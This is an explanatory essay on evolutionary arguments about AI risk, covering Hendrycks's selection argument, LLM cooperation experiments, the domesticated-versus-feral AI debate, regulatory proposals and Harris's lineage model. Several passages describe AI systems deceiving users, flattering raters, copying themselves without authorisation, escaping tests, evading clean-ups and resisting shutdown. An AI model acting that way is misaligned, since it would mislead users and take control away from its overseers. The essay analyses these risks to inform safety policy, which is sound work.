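Hendrycks acknowledges that the coalition fails if one AI is stronger than all the others together, and that its AI members might turn against the people. Enforcement also requires good detection. If an AI gains 10 units by cheating and its whole future is worth 100, even the largest possible penalty, permanent shutdown, deters cheating only if the chance of detection is above 10%. He notes that thousands of generations of punishment haven't eliminated human aggression and deception, because people inclined to cheat often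 do so only when they expect to get away with it.

Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent AIs would work out that they ought to treat people well. This would protect people only if AIs could discover moral truths by reasoning, those truths were good for people, and the AIs acted on them. An AI that discovered it ought to maximise total pleasure, for example, might conclude that people use too much space and energy. Hendrycks accepts that all three conditions could hold, but thinks it would be foolish to rely on them.

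### His remedies

Hendrycks compares his proposals to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover:

- **Better objectives.** Developers should reward AIs in ways that are hard to exploit, and have them weigh several moral views. In a simulated "moral parliament", a theory that people think has a 40% chance of being right would get 40% of the delegates.
- **Internal safeguards.** An artificial conscience could block harmful actions, and other tools could inspect an AI for signs of deception.
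- **A Leviathan.** AIs with different goals, together with people, could restrain any AI that seeks too much power.
- **Regulation.** Governments could supervise AI as strictly as they supervise aviation, where a regulator approves new aircraft before they enter service.
- **International cooperation.** Companies and states could agree to reduce the pressure to compete.
- **Caution about rights.** People should avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, and avoid building AIs that can suffer or deserve rights.

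By Hendrycks's own argument, better objectives and internal safeguards can't be enough, because if making an AI honest worsens its performance, a developer who does so will lose customers to one who doesn't. Regulation and international agreements could prevent this by changing which systems are fittest, as Bostrom's tax on fitness-maximisers would, so better objectives and safeguards depend on them.

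The caution about giving AIs rights is meant to preserve people's ability to decide which AIs spread. But withholding rights could be a serious injustice if AIs turned out to have interests, which is a good reason to take the advice about suffering at least as seriously.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he reports that Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80% and asks why someone so worried offers verbal arguments instead of a formal model. Economics and evolutionary biology have many such models, and building one might reveal ways to avoid doom.

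Cowen wants any model to include two things. First, people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 because it was better, and few employers look for ruthless assistants. Second, people can offer AIs the contracts studied in principal-agent theory, where an employer who can't observe an agent's effort pays by results. Such a contract may induce an AI that is indifferent to risk to work as well as its employer could wish. An AI that dislikes risk will work less hard, but probably still do a fair amount. If AIs did nothing useful, people would stop investing in them.

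A small model shows what the first point changes. Suppose that an honest assistant is worth 10 to its users and looks it. A deceptive one is worth only 8 but seems to be worth 11, except to users who catch it out, who reject it. If assistants spread in proportion to how good they seem, the deceptive one spreads faster when

$$11(1 - q) > 10$$

where $q$ is the share of users who catch it out. That is true if $q$ is below about 9%. Above that, human choice favours honesty. Cowen is therefore right that human choice belongs in the model, and Hendrycks is right that selection by satisfied users doesn't guarantee honest AI. Whether deception spreads depends on how well people can detect it, which may become harder as AIs improve.

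Contracts are limited too, because they work only on an agent that wants the payment and can't get more by stealing. Cowen expects both mechanisms to work at least for a while but doesn't say how long, so his objection leaves open what would happen if people no longer chose which AIs spread. Harris has since built a formal model of AIs that design their successors. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild.

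### Generosity in the donor game

Researchers have tested a narrower question by having language models play games and copying the players that do best. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) used a game about reputation. Twelve agents, based on the same model, started with 10 units each. In every round, one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received double the amount given. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its partner to give anything back, but it could see how generous that partner had been to others.

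After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran this experiment five times for each of three models. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average and so ended up richer. Those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those based on GPT-4o became slightly less generous in every run.

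Small differences in initial generosity seemed to affect whether a run succeeded. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failed runs. Letting agents spend resources to punish a partner made Claude agents richer, though they hardly used the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

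These results don't show that selection caused the changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, this difference belongs in the transmission term. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that the models may have revised strategies in different directions regardless of which agents survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this possibility by adding a condition without selection for comparison. It also hides the market's rules from the agents so they can't plan around them.

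### Tournaments with a short or long future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put different models in the same population to play the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors score less than two cooperators.

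Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player can punish a defection later. Payne and Alloui-Cros varied the chance, $p$, that a match would end after each move. One possible opponent cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the match. If we ignore the researchers' limit of 30 moves, a player who always cooperates with this opponent expects $3/p$ points, and a player who always defects expects $5 + (1-p)/p$. Always cooperating therefore scores higher if $p$ is below 50%.

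Each of the main tournaments started with two copies each of ten simple programmed strategies and two language models. After every phase, players multiplied according to the square of their score relative to the average. The table shows the results for the more advanced pair of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Chance that the match ends after each move | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
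| Expected points from always cooperating | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Expected points from always defecting | 14 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Gemini's cooperation rate | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate | 88% | 87% | 96% |
| Copies of Gemini in the last phase | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Copies of GPT-4o mini in the last phase | 3 | 2 | 0 |

When matches were likely to be short, Gemini defected almost every time and took over two thirds of the population. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. The only other survivor was a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent. The survivors would therefore have earned about 1 point a move from each other, when they could have had 3. Hendrycks fears this pattern, in which selection rewards exploitation and leaves even the winners worse off than they could have been.

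It didn't appear in the longer games. In another tournament, with a 10% chance of ending after each round, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini and GPT-4o mini played against each other, a programmed strategy that tried to predict its opponents, and a random player. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was the most forgiving, cooperating again 63% of the time after an opponent exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies, and Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

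Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each core tournament only once, so differences of one or two copies may be due to chance. They also told every model to maximise its own score, so Gemini's ruthlessness may show how well it followed instructions rather than how it would behave with other goals.

### Group size and newer models

Experiments with newer models suggest that group size matters as well as the length of the game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where individuals can profit at the group's expense. In simulations where users copied whichever agents earned the most, selfish strategies came to dominate large groups in all three games, and welfare fell. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games.

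Random variation helps to explain the difference. If half of all agents are selfish and groups form at random, the selfish share typically differs from 50% by about 25 percentage points in groups of four, but by 5 points in groups of 100. Large groups are therefore much alike, so selection between them has little effect. The simulation leaves out brand loyalty, the cost of switching and anything else users might care about besides earnings, so it applies best to markets where buyers look only at performance.

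*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) finds that a larger population can help cooperation. In its game, AI models contribute to a shared target and risk losses if their group misses it. When all the competitors played in the same group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often than when the researchers chose models at random. When there were at least seven or eight competitors, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead, if the risk was moderate or high.

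The two results are compatible because the first comes from varying how many agents share an outcome, and the second from varying how many compete to be copied. When there is only one group, an agent can win by giving less than the others in it. In a larger population, it also has to outdo agents in other groups, some of which may have cooperated successfully. The second result is fragile, though, because the winner can change if selection is weak or if the researchers remove one of the models.

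*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) builds on earlier work in which models write complete strategies in ordinary language, which researchers then turn into competing programs. It raises the possibility that better reasoning in more capable models will make aggressive strategies more effective, and so reduce cooperative agents' current advantage over aggressive ones.

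Researchers also cannot infer what selection would produce from how today's models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares evolutionary predictions with the behaviour of five language models as the stakes rise. In one standard evolutionary model, an agent copies a more successful rival with a probability that depends on the gap between their payoffs. In suitable units, the probability is 73% for a gap of 1 and more than 99.9% for a gap of 10. Raising the stakes widens the gap, so defection spreads more decisively in the evolutionary model. But the five language models, taken together, became more cooperative. Their developers had already fixed their behaviour, and nobody was replacing the ones that earned less.

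All these games also leave out humans. The agents can help or exploit only each other, whereas Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with one another while excluding humanity. Neither the generous Claude agents nor the ruthless Gemini agents therefore show whether he is right. Cooperation between AIs could even harm people. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents representing different companies might collude to manipulate prices, which would count as successful cooperation in a game that didn't include the customers.

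## Breeding or wild selection: the dispute over evolvable AI

In the donor game and the tournaments, researchers decided which agents to copy. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich think people control reproduction in the AI industry too, and that Hendrycks underestimates how much this matters. They agree that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but so does dog breeding, which has made many dogs gentler.

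### How Darwinian AI development is

Hendrycks himself writes that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the risk becomes a question of degree. To judge the degree, Boudry and Friederich use the "Darwinian space" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, which places each population on several scales. These include how faithfully members pass on their traits, whether small changes in form bring small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on a member's own characteristics rather than on luck. Populations that score high on every scale are paradigm cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which can grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate.

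This table compares a paradigm case with AI development, mostly following Boudry and Friederich:

| Feature | Paradigm case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with rare errors | Almost perfect for a file, much looser between versions |
| Variation | Mostly small and undirected | Often large and designed |
| Descent | A branching tree | Tangled, because developers borrow from one another |
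| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Accurate copying matters because selection can't otherwise build anything complicated. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that poor copying prevents cumulative evolution, in which improvements pile up over many generations. Suppose that firms with a certain set of 100 practices found 20% more new firms than their rivals do. If a new firm copies each practice correctly with probability $a$, the full set spreads only when

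$$1.2 \times a^{100} > 1$$

This requires a copying accuracy above 99.8%. At 99%, only 37% of new firms inherit the full set, so the set dies out despite its advantage. Living cells copy DNA far more accurately. Boudry and Friederich cite at most about one mutation per ten billion letters in organisms such as plants and animals.

Computers copy files so accurately that copying errors are an unlikely source of new AI systems. Most variants come from training and redesign, and a new version may lose much of what made the last one distinctive. In Parikh's census of language models, for example, the successors to DeepSeek's most unusual model gave much more ordinary answers. Heredity is therefore almost perfect among copies of one model but unreliable between versions, which makes it harder for selection to accumulate small improvements in a trait that nobody deliberately preserves.

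Boudry and Friederich consider the last row of the table the most important. Designers can direct evolution by choosing which changes to make or which variants to keep, and choosing which variants to keep has more influence on the result. Even if every mutation is random, a breeder who keeps only the tamest animals will end up with tame animals.

### Dogs, aeroplanes and feral AI

Charles Darwin introduced natural selection by way of breeding. Biologists can often ignore the difference, but Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks can't. His definition of natural selection includes breeding, but his conclusion that selection favours selfishness holds reliably only where selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses what reproduces. Breeders usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from reproducing, so aggression towards people lowers a dog's fitness.

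They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass it more clearly. They point out that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. AI systems now help to design their successors, but companies still decide which ones to train and release.

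Domesticated AI could still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its deadliest AI systems would be domesticating them in the same sense. The comparison shifts the question from whether selection will make AI selfish to what the breeders want and whether they can get it.

Hendrycks fears that competition might stop breeders from getting what they want. Boudry and Friederich reply that commercial competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the costs that followed the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to weaken its safety standards.

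They also explain why AI may be harder to make safe than a reactor. A reactor can fail in a limited number of well-understood ways, whereas a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in many unrelated ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models. In their view, people can still guide selection despite these differences. Breeders did so for thousands of years without knowing any genetics, though they sometimes produced unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

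The comparison with aviation is also weak because airline passengers are on board when a plane crashes, which gives them a strong interest in safety. When an AI system harms somebody other than its owner, the seller may not lose customers, so safety will depend more on regulation and liability.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people lost control of how AI systems reproduce. Systems that copied themselves without supervision would be feral, like domestic animals that have escaped and breed on their own. If they also varied and competed for computing time and money, selection would favour those best at surviving and acquiring resources, and these systems might resist being switched off. This could happen by accident or because somebody deliberately set up such a contest.

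bturtel's essay *Darwin's LLMs* compares such an escape to one theory of how viruses began, in which some genetic elements inside cells mutated in ways that let them move between cells, then evolved to infect them. Unlike a virus, which could begin only by a lucky mutation, an AI system might look for an opportunity to escape. It would also start with whatever habits its developers had given it. One reader of Boudry's later criticism pointed out that feral dogs are not wolves and still wag their tails. How long inherited docility lasted would depend on how much it slowed a system's spread.

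Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent AI systems, even if they did escape, would let blind evolution shape them. Such systems could plan their own improvement, much as people have increasingly replaced natural selection with deliberate breeding. This is plausible for a single system with no rivals. But if many systems compete, planning doesn't remove selection between them, because a system that plans its successors carefully can still lose to one whose successors spread faster.

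### Why breeding for intelligence may differ

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry replied in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller studies how viruses evolve, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Szathmáry is a biologist known for his work on major transitions in evolution, in which entities that once reproduced separately become parts of a new whole. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems "whose components, learning rules, and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution".

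The three distinguish two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems are copied. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves, and which ones persist depends on how they fare in an open environment. The breeder scenario is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the paper's examples, including programs that improve the instructions given to language models by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the results. Another example is AutoML-Zero, in which short programs built from basic mathematical operations evolved until they rediscovered core ideas of machine learning.

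For the ecosystem scenario, the paper cites simulations such as Tierra, where parasites evolved without anyone designing them. In a later system called Avida, programs live in separate areas of memory and earn rewards for logic tasks. When hosts and parasites evolved together there, their competition repeatedly produced more complex functions. The three conclude that selfish behaviour is the default when self-copying variants compete in an ecosystem. They consider the breeder scenario less dangerous, but not safe.

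Their main objection to the comparison with domestication is that breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Farmers chose cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help an AI system escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, whereas selecting for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

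The argument depends on how the two traits are linked. Suppose a developer tests four models and keeps the two with the highest scores. The last two columns show how controllable each model is, out of 10.

| Model | Test score | Control rating if linked to score | Control rating if unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 70 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 90 | 6 | 7 |
| Average of all four | 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
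| Average of C and D | 85 | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The developer looks only at test scores in both cases, but if the traits are linked, control falls anyway. A careful developer could insist on a control rating of at least 7 and release model C, but would then have to compete with anyone willing to release D.

Boudry criticises this argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, saying that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. For decades people have selected chess programs for playing strength, and programs that can beat any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

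He is right that intelligence and ambition are different, but chess is an easy case because a chess program can only choose moves. An AI agent that writes software and manages computer accounts has skills that would also help it escape. The chess example concerns whether a system would try to escape, while the paper is largely about whether people could stop it. Developers who select for useful skills may therefore make a system harder to control without giving it any goal of escaping. This would matter if that goal came from elsewhere, such as a careless instruction or a malicious user.

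Many writers on AI risk argue that dangerous motives could also arise through instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. If he is wrong, selecting for ability could be enough to produce dangerous motives, even without blind selection.

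The three authors add that an organism doesn't need to be clever to do harm. The rabies virus changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released large amounts of oxygen, made much of the Earth uninhabitable for older forms of life.

### When control is imperfect

The paper also warns that weak control can make matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, any attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing will favour those that can evade it, unless the attempt succeeds completely.

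Suppose that a clean-up removes 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only half of those with a trick for evading it, and that the survivors then multiply until there are as many programs as before. Each clean-up increases the ratio of evasive to ordinary programs by a factor of 50. If evasive programs start as one in a million, they make up 11% of the population after three clean-ups and 86% after four.

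But this requires an evasive program to exist at the start. If there are only 1,000 programs, all ordinary, two clean-ups in quick succession have a 90% chance of removing them all. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it comes early enough. Smallpox, the only infectious disease that people have eradicated according to Quillette, disappeared even though vaccination never reached everyone.

Boudry thinks feral AI will probably appear at some point and accepts that it would be very hard to eliminate, but he doubts it would end the world. Some computer viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet security companies have been fighting them for decades without a catastrophe. Parasites also rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects a long arms race in which tame AI systems help people hunt down feral ones.

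The comparison with parasites is less reassuring than it seems. A parasite that kills its only hosts dies with them, which limits the damage it can do. AI systems would have a similar reason to spare people only while people supplied their electricity and hardware. Once they no longer needed people, they would compete with them for resources, and competitors sometimes drive each other to extinction. Boudry concedes that early humans exterminated many large animals, but replies that those animals had no equally clever allies. His optimism therefore depends on the tame systems staying tame and being at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

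### Many breeders

Domestication requires someone to control a population's reproduction, but AI has no single breeder. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and copy. The April paper says that where users, hobbyists and competitors choose among variants, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for skill at hacking.

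Boudry answers that most domestication worked this way. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from thousands of people making their own choices without a central programme, often without thinking about the long-term effects. Because these people wanted different things, they produced many kinds of dog. He agrees that people may breed AI for bad purposes, but he compares the result to cigarettes, which their makers designed to be addictive, and blames the harm on human greed rather than selfish machines.

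That may be the right explanation, but it doesn't reduce the harm. Variety among breeders is also less reassuring when one mistake is enough. If 1,000 developers each have a 0.1% chance of releasing a system that can spread on its own, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

The two sides also combine the questions of who makes the copies and what determines which variants survive. People control both for crops but neither for bacteria in a hospital, though their antibiotics strongly affect which bacteria survive. People can also select for something nobody wants. Farmers who weeded rice fields by hand pulled up the grasses they could recognise, and one kind of barnyard grass evolved to look like young rice. Human choice drove the evolution of a kind of deception. Open-weight models are closer to crops because people still do most of the copying, but no one can recall a bad variant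 once others have it.

### What tests can reveal

PNAS published a short version of Boudry's criticisms as *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but said the paper overstated how close it is. In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong. As AI systems grow more complex, people will have to judge them by their outward behaviour, which biologists call the phenotype. Such tests can easily miss rare failures.

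Part of the difficulty is that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose a system behaves disastrously once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 independent tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the system a billion tasks, it will fail about 10,000 times. After $n$ tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, which here is 3 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

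In his rejoinder, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that such testing carries some risk but points out that breeders have always relied on it. Dog breeders chose animals by how they looked and behaved, without knowing anything about their genes. This answers the claim that selection by outward behaviour is blind, but not the claim about rare failures. Those are more dangerous in AI because millions of people may be using copies of the same model, whereas a vicious dog doesn't share its exact flaw with the rest of its breed.

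### Whether models deceive, and who benefits

The reply also warns that deception, whether evolved or trained, gives AI systems leverage over people. Systems could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies of themselves with differences that later copies inherit. Müller and colleagues think this could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes spread because the markings fool predators. When a model produces a lie, he argues, whether anyone believes it has no effect on the model's future copies. He thinks models trained on human writing lie when the context calls for it, just as they declare undying love in a romance. If developers notice the lying, they retrain the model, so deception lowers the model's chances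 of reproducing.

Boudry is probably right about where much of this behaviour comes from, but he goes too far in saying that it has no effect on a model's spread. He describes today's models as sycophantic, and they became so partly because the people who rated their answers liked flattery. A model that seems better than it is can win customers, as the earlier calculation about honest and deceptive assistants showed. Retraining also removes only the deception that developers detect, much as weeding removed only the grass that farmers could recognise. But nobody has shown that this has made models steadily more deceptive.

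The engineer Eric Drexler has a more general reason to doubt that AI development breeds selfish systems. As Boudry quotes him, selection in machine learning acts on a model's parameters, its architecture and the way developers train it, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. Many AI products are also temporary assemblies, in which a single request may start dozens of specialised models that work together briefly and then stop. Unlike an animal, such an assembly has no continuing existence that selection could preserve.

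Drexler's point applies better to training than to what happens afterwards, when customers choose between finished products and companies drop those that fail. Some writers on AI risk go further and argue that selection acts on everything that affects whether a system persists, including its chips, its firmware and how companies deploy it. On this view, even a single AI with no rivals would contain a population of parts that it has to replace, and over time selection would favour the parts and processes best at maintaining themselves, even if they made the planet less habitable for people.

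Lewontin's conditions don't limit selection to software, so this is possible in principle. But chips don't reproduce. Factories make them from a design, and a fault in one chip normally disappears with it. The argument would work only if changes survived from one replacement to the next, despite checks of each part against the design. People also still decide which chips to make and where to use them.

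### How close the danger is

In April, according to The Brighter Side of News, the three authors wrote that no known AI agent could fully replicate itself. By July, Müller and colleagues were citing tests in which AI systems had copied themselves, in some cases onto other computers without authorisation. That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers of Boudry's rejoinder took the break-in as evidence against him.

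To count as evolution, such behaviour would have to meet all of Lewontin's conditions. A program that makes identical copies of itself doesn't meet them all. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* points out that a program that improves itself without reproducing doesn't either.

The self-replication tests show that one of the conditions is within reach. They don't show that the copies had heritable differences, or that such differences helped some spread further, and Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour they cite is "not yet a consequence of evolution". The break-in at Hugging Face shows that people can lose control of agents during a test, which weakens Boudry's claim that AI has always been fully domesticated. But escaping isn't the same as reproducing without human control. Agents might pass instructions or stored memories to one another, and these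 could vary and be inherited. Someone would still have to show that certain instructions spread because they made the agents carrying them more successful.

The two sides also disagree about how close existing research comes to the ecosystem scenario. The April paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, as a sign that AI development is moving that way. Boudry replies that people set the programming tests that largely determine which of its agents have offspring. He is right that people control the selection, but such a system already produces inherited variation. If someone gave it access to the internet and the means to pay for its own computing, it would need few new abilities to evolve in the wild.

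AI could also evolve quickly. *The evolution of AI*, a commentary by Rob Brooks in Open Forum, compares how AI systems might acquire new code to how bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated species. An AI system might even work out which function it needs and search for code that provides it. It is therefore risky to infer from the slow evolution of animals that people would have plenty of time to react.

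### Caution and its costs

Müller and colleagues argue against waiting for certainty before acting. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because some experts think AI could lead to societal collapse, Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They add that they and Hendrycks independently reached similar intuitions about the need for regulation.

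Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths. Opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more coal, and several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He allows that a stricter rule may make sense for irreversible catastrophes. He also doubts that technical experts are good judges of what an AI system would want, because people tend to project human drives onto machines.

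His examples are a stronger objection to planning for the worst case than to the Rio Declaration, which asks for cost-effective measures. Suppose a rule would cost society 1 unit and a disaster would cost 10,000. The rule is worth having if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 1 in 10,000. A halt to all AI research would cost far more than 1 unit and would need a much larger benefit to justify it. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would cost little, since few useful products need to copy themselves without permission.

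This may explain why the two sides agree about such a ban. Boudry endorses it because a few million generations of competition could make self-copying programs dangerous even if they wanted nothing. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon the danger will arrive and how bad it would be.

### Turning the distinction into rules

The April paper proposes controls on each part of the evolutionary process. The Brighter Side of News describes the main ones:

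- Replication: an AI system would need human approval before it could deploy or host itself.
- Heredity: developers would record and review adapters, which are small additions that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine several models into one.
- Selection: routine tests would make deception costly, so that deceptive systems lost their advantage.

The paper also calls for licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, central human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". Such control would be hard to reconcile with open-weight models, because a developer who publishes a model gives up control over who copies it.

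Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for a regulator. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances of itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can change them, for example by rewriting its own code or merging with another model.
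- Something rewards some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or institutions.

Developers of powerful agents would have to record each version's descent, including the instructions and memories it inherited. They could not release a system able to acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke, and the system would have to pass shutdown tests, including under unfamiliar conditions.

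The five properties help to distinguish cases that people in the debate tend to confuse. A program that makes perfect copies of itself has the first property but may lack the third. The Darwin Gödel Machine has the first four, and mainly lacks free access to the outside world. The list doesn't specify who chooses the winners, so it would flag a closely supervised breeding experiment as well as a feral population. Including both is reasonable for an early warning, because a supervised system with the first four properties might need only an internet connection to become feral.

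Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of those they propose are prohibitions or required safeguards without numbers. A regulator would still have to decide how much an agent may remember between tasks, or how many instances it may start before it counts as replicating. Records of descent might be the most useful part of the proposal, since they could show whether a trait such as deceptiveness was becoming more common over generations, and whether systems with that trait were leaving more successors than others.

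## Harris's mathematical model of AIs that design their successors

Tyler Cowen wanted a formal model of selection among AI systems, and Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has built one. In it, AI systems design the next generation, and people decide how much computing power each design receives. This is an unusual breeder scenario because people can only choose among the designs that the AI systems produce.

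### A tree of possible programs

Harris treats each AI system as a program. The number of programs that would fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash or loop endlessly, but a tiny fraction could design working successors, and Harris models those.

Each program has some probability of designing each possible successor. People don't control these probabilities, which depend on how the program works, but they do control its fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they give to its successors. They might base fitness on how well the program does some other job, or on their own judgement after talking to it. A program that often crashes before finishing a design has lower fitness, and one that can never produce a successor has zero fitness.

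The model calculates each new generation by multiplying the quantity of each program by its fitness and dividing the result among its successors according to their probabilities. For example, if a program with a fitness of 3 designs successor A with probability 2/3 and successor B with probability 1/3, one unit of the program becomes two units of A and one of B.

The possible designs form a tree whose branches never lead back to an earlier program, and even an exact copy counts as a new point on the tree. Biological mutations are roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a balance in which selection removes harmful mutations as fast as they arise. Harris expects no such balance among AI systems that redesign themselves, because they have little reason to recreate an earlier design.

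### The lineage exponent

A program's lineage exponent is the long-run growth rate of all its descendants taken together. If one unit of program $n$ has $Z_n(s)$ units of descendants after $s$ generations, the exponent is

$$g_n = \lim_{s \to \infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

An exponent of 1.5 means that in the long run the lineage grows by an average of 50% per generation.

Suppose that program A has a fitness of 5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. Program B has a fitness of 0.5, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's lineage is ten times as large as B's. B's lineage overtakes A's in the ninth generation and is 36 times as large by the twentieth. Anyone who allocated computing power based on the first generation would have chosen A, the wrong program in the long run. In Lenski's experiment, the eventual winners were also behind at generation 500.

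The exponent uses the ordinary mean fitness of the lineage's members within each generation, then takes the geometric mean of those averages across generations. As a result, risky lineages can do surprisingly well. Compare a cautious lineage, whose members all have a fitness of 1.9, with a reckless one, in which every working program designs a successor with a fitness of 4 half the time and a complete failure the other half. The reckless lineage wins because its mean fitness is 2 in every generation, even though half its members are always useless. The specialist in the earlier example of good and bad years died out because all its members suffered in the same year. In the reckless lineage, failures and successes occur in the same generation, so the successes make up for the failures.

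A program's exponent can never exceed its parent's, because the parent's descendants include all of the program's own. So no program on the tree has a higher exponent than the original. If every program has a well-defined exponent, a branch with a lower exponent than the original's may flourish for a while, but its share of the population will eventually shrink towards zero.

Equal exponents don't guarantee survival. Harris compares a lineage with a constant fitness of 1 to one whose fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but after 99 generations the second lineage is only a hundredth of its original size, and its share continues to fall. Some lineages have no exponent because their growth rate alternates between high and low for longer and longer periods. Such a lineage can repeatedly come close to taking over without ever doing so permanently.

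### A tree with two branches at every step

Harris illustrates the exponent with a tree in which every program has two possible successors, one better and one worse, each with a probability of 50%. The original program has a fitness of 1. The first redesign raises or lowers fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8, and so on, so fitness always stays between 0 and 2.

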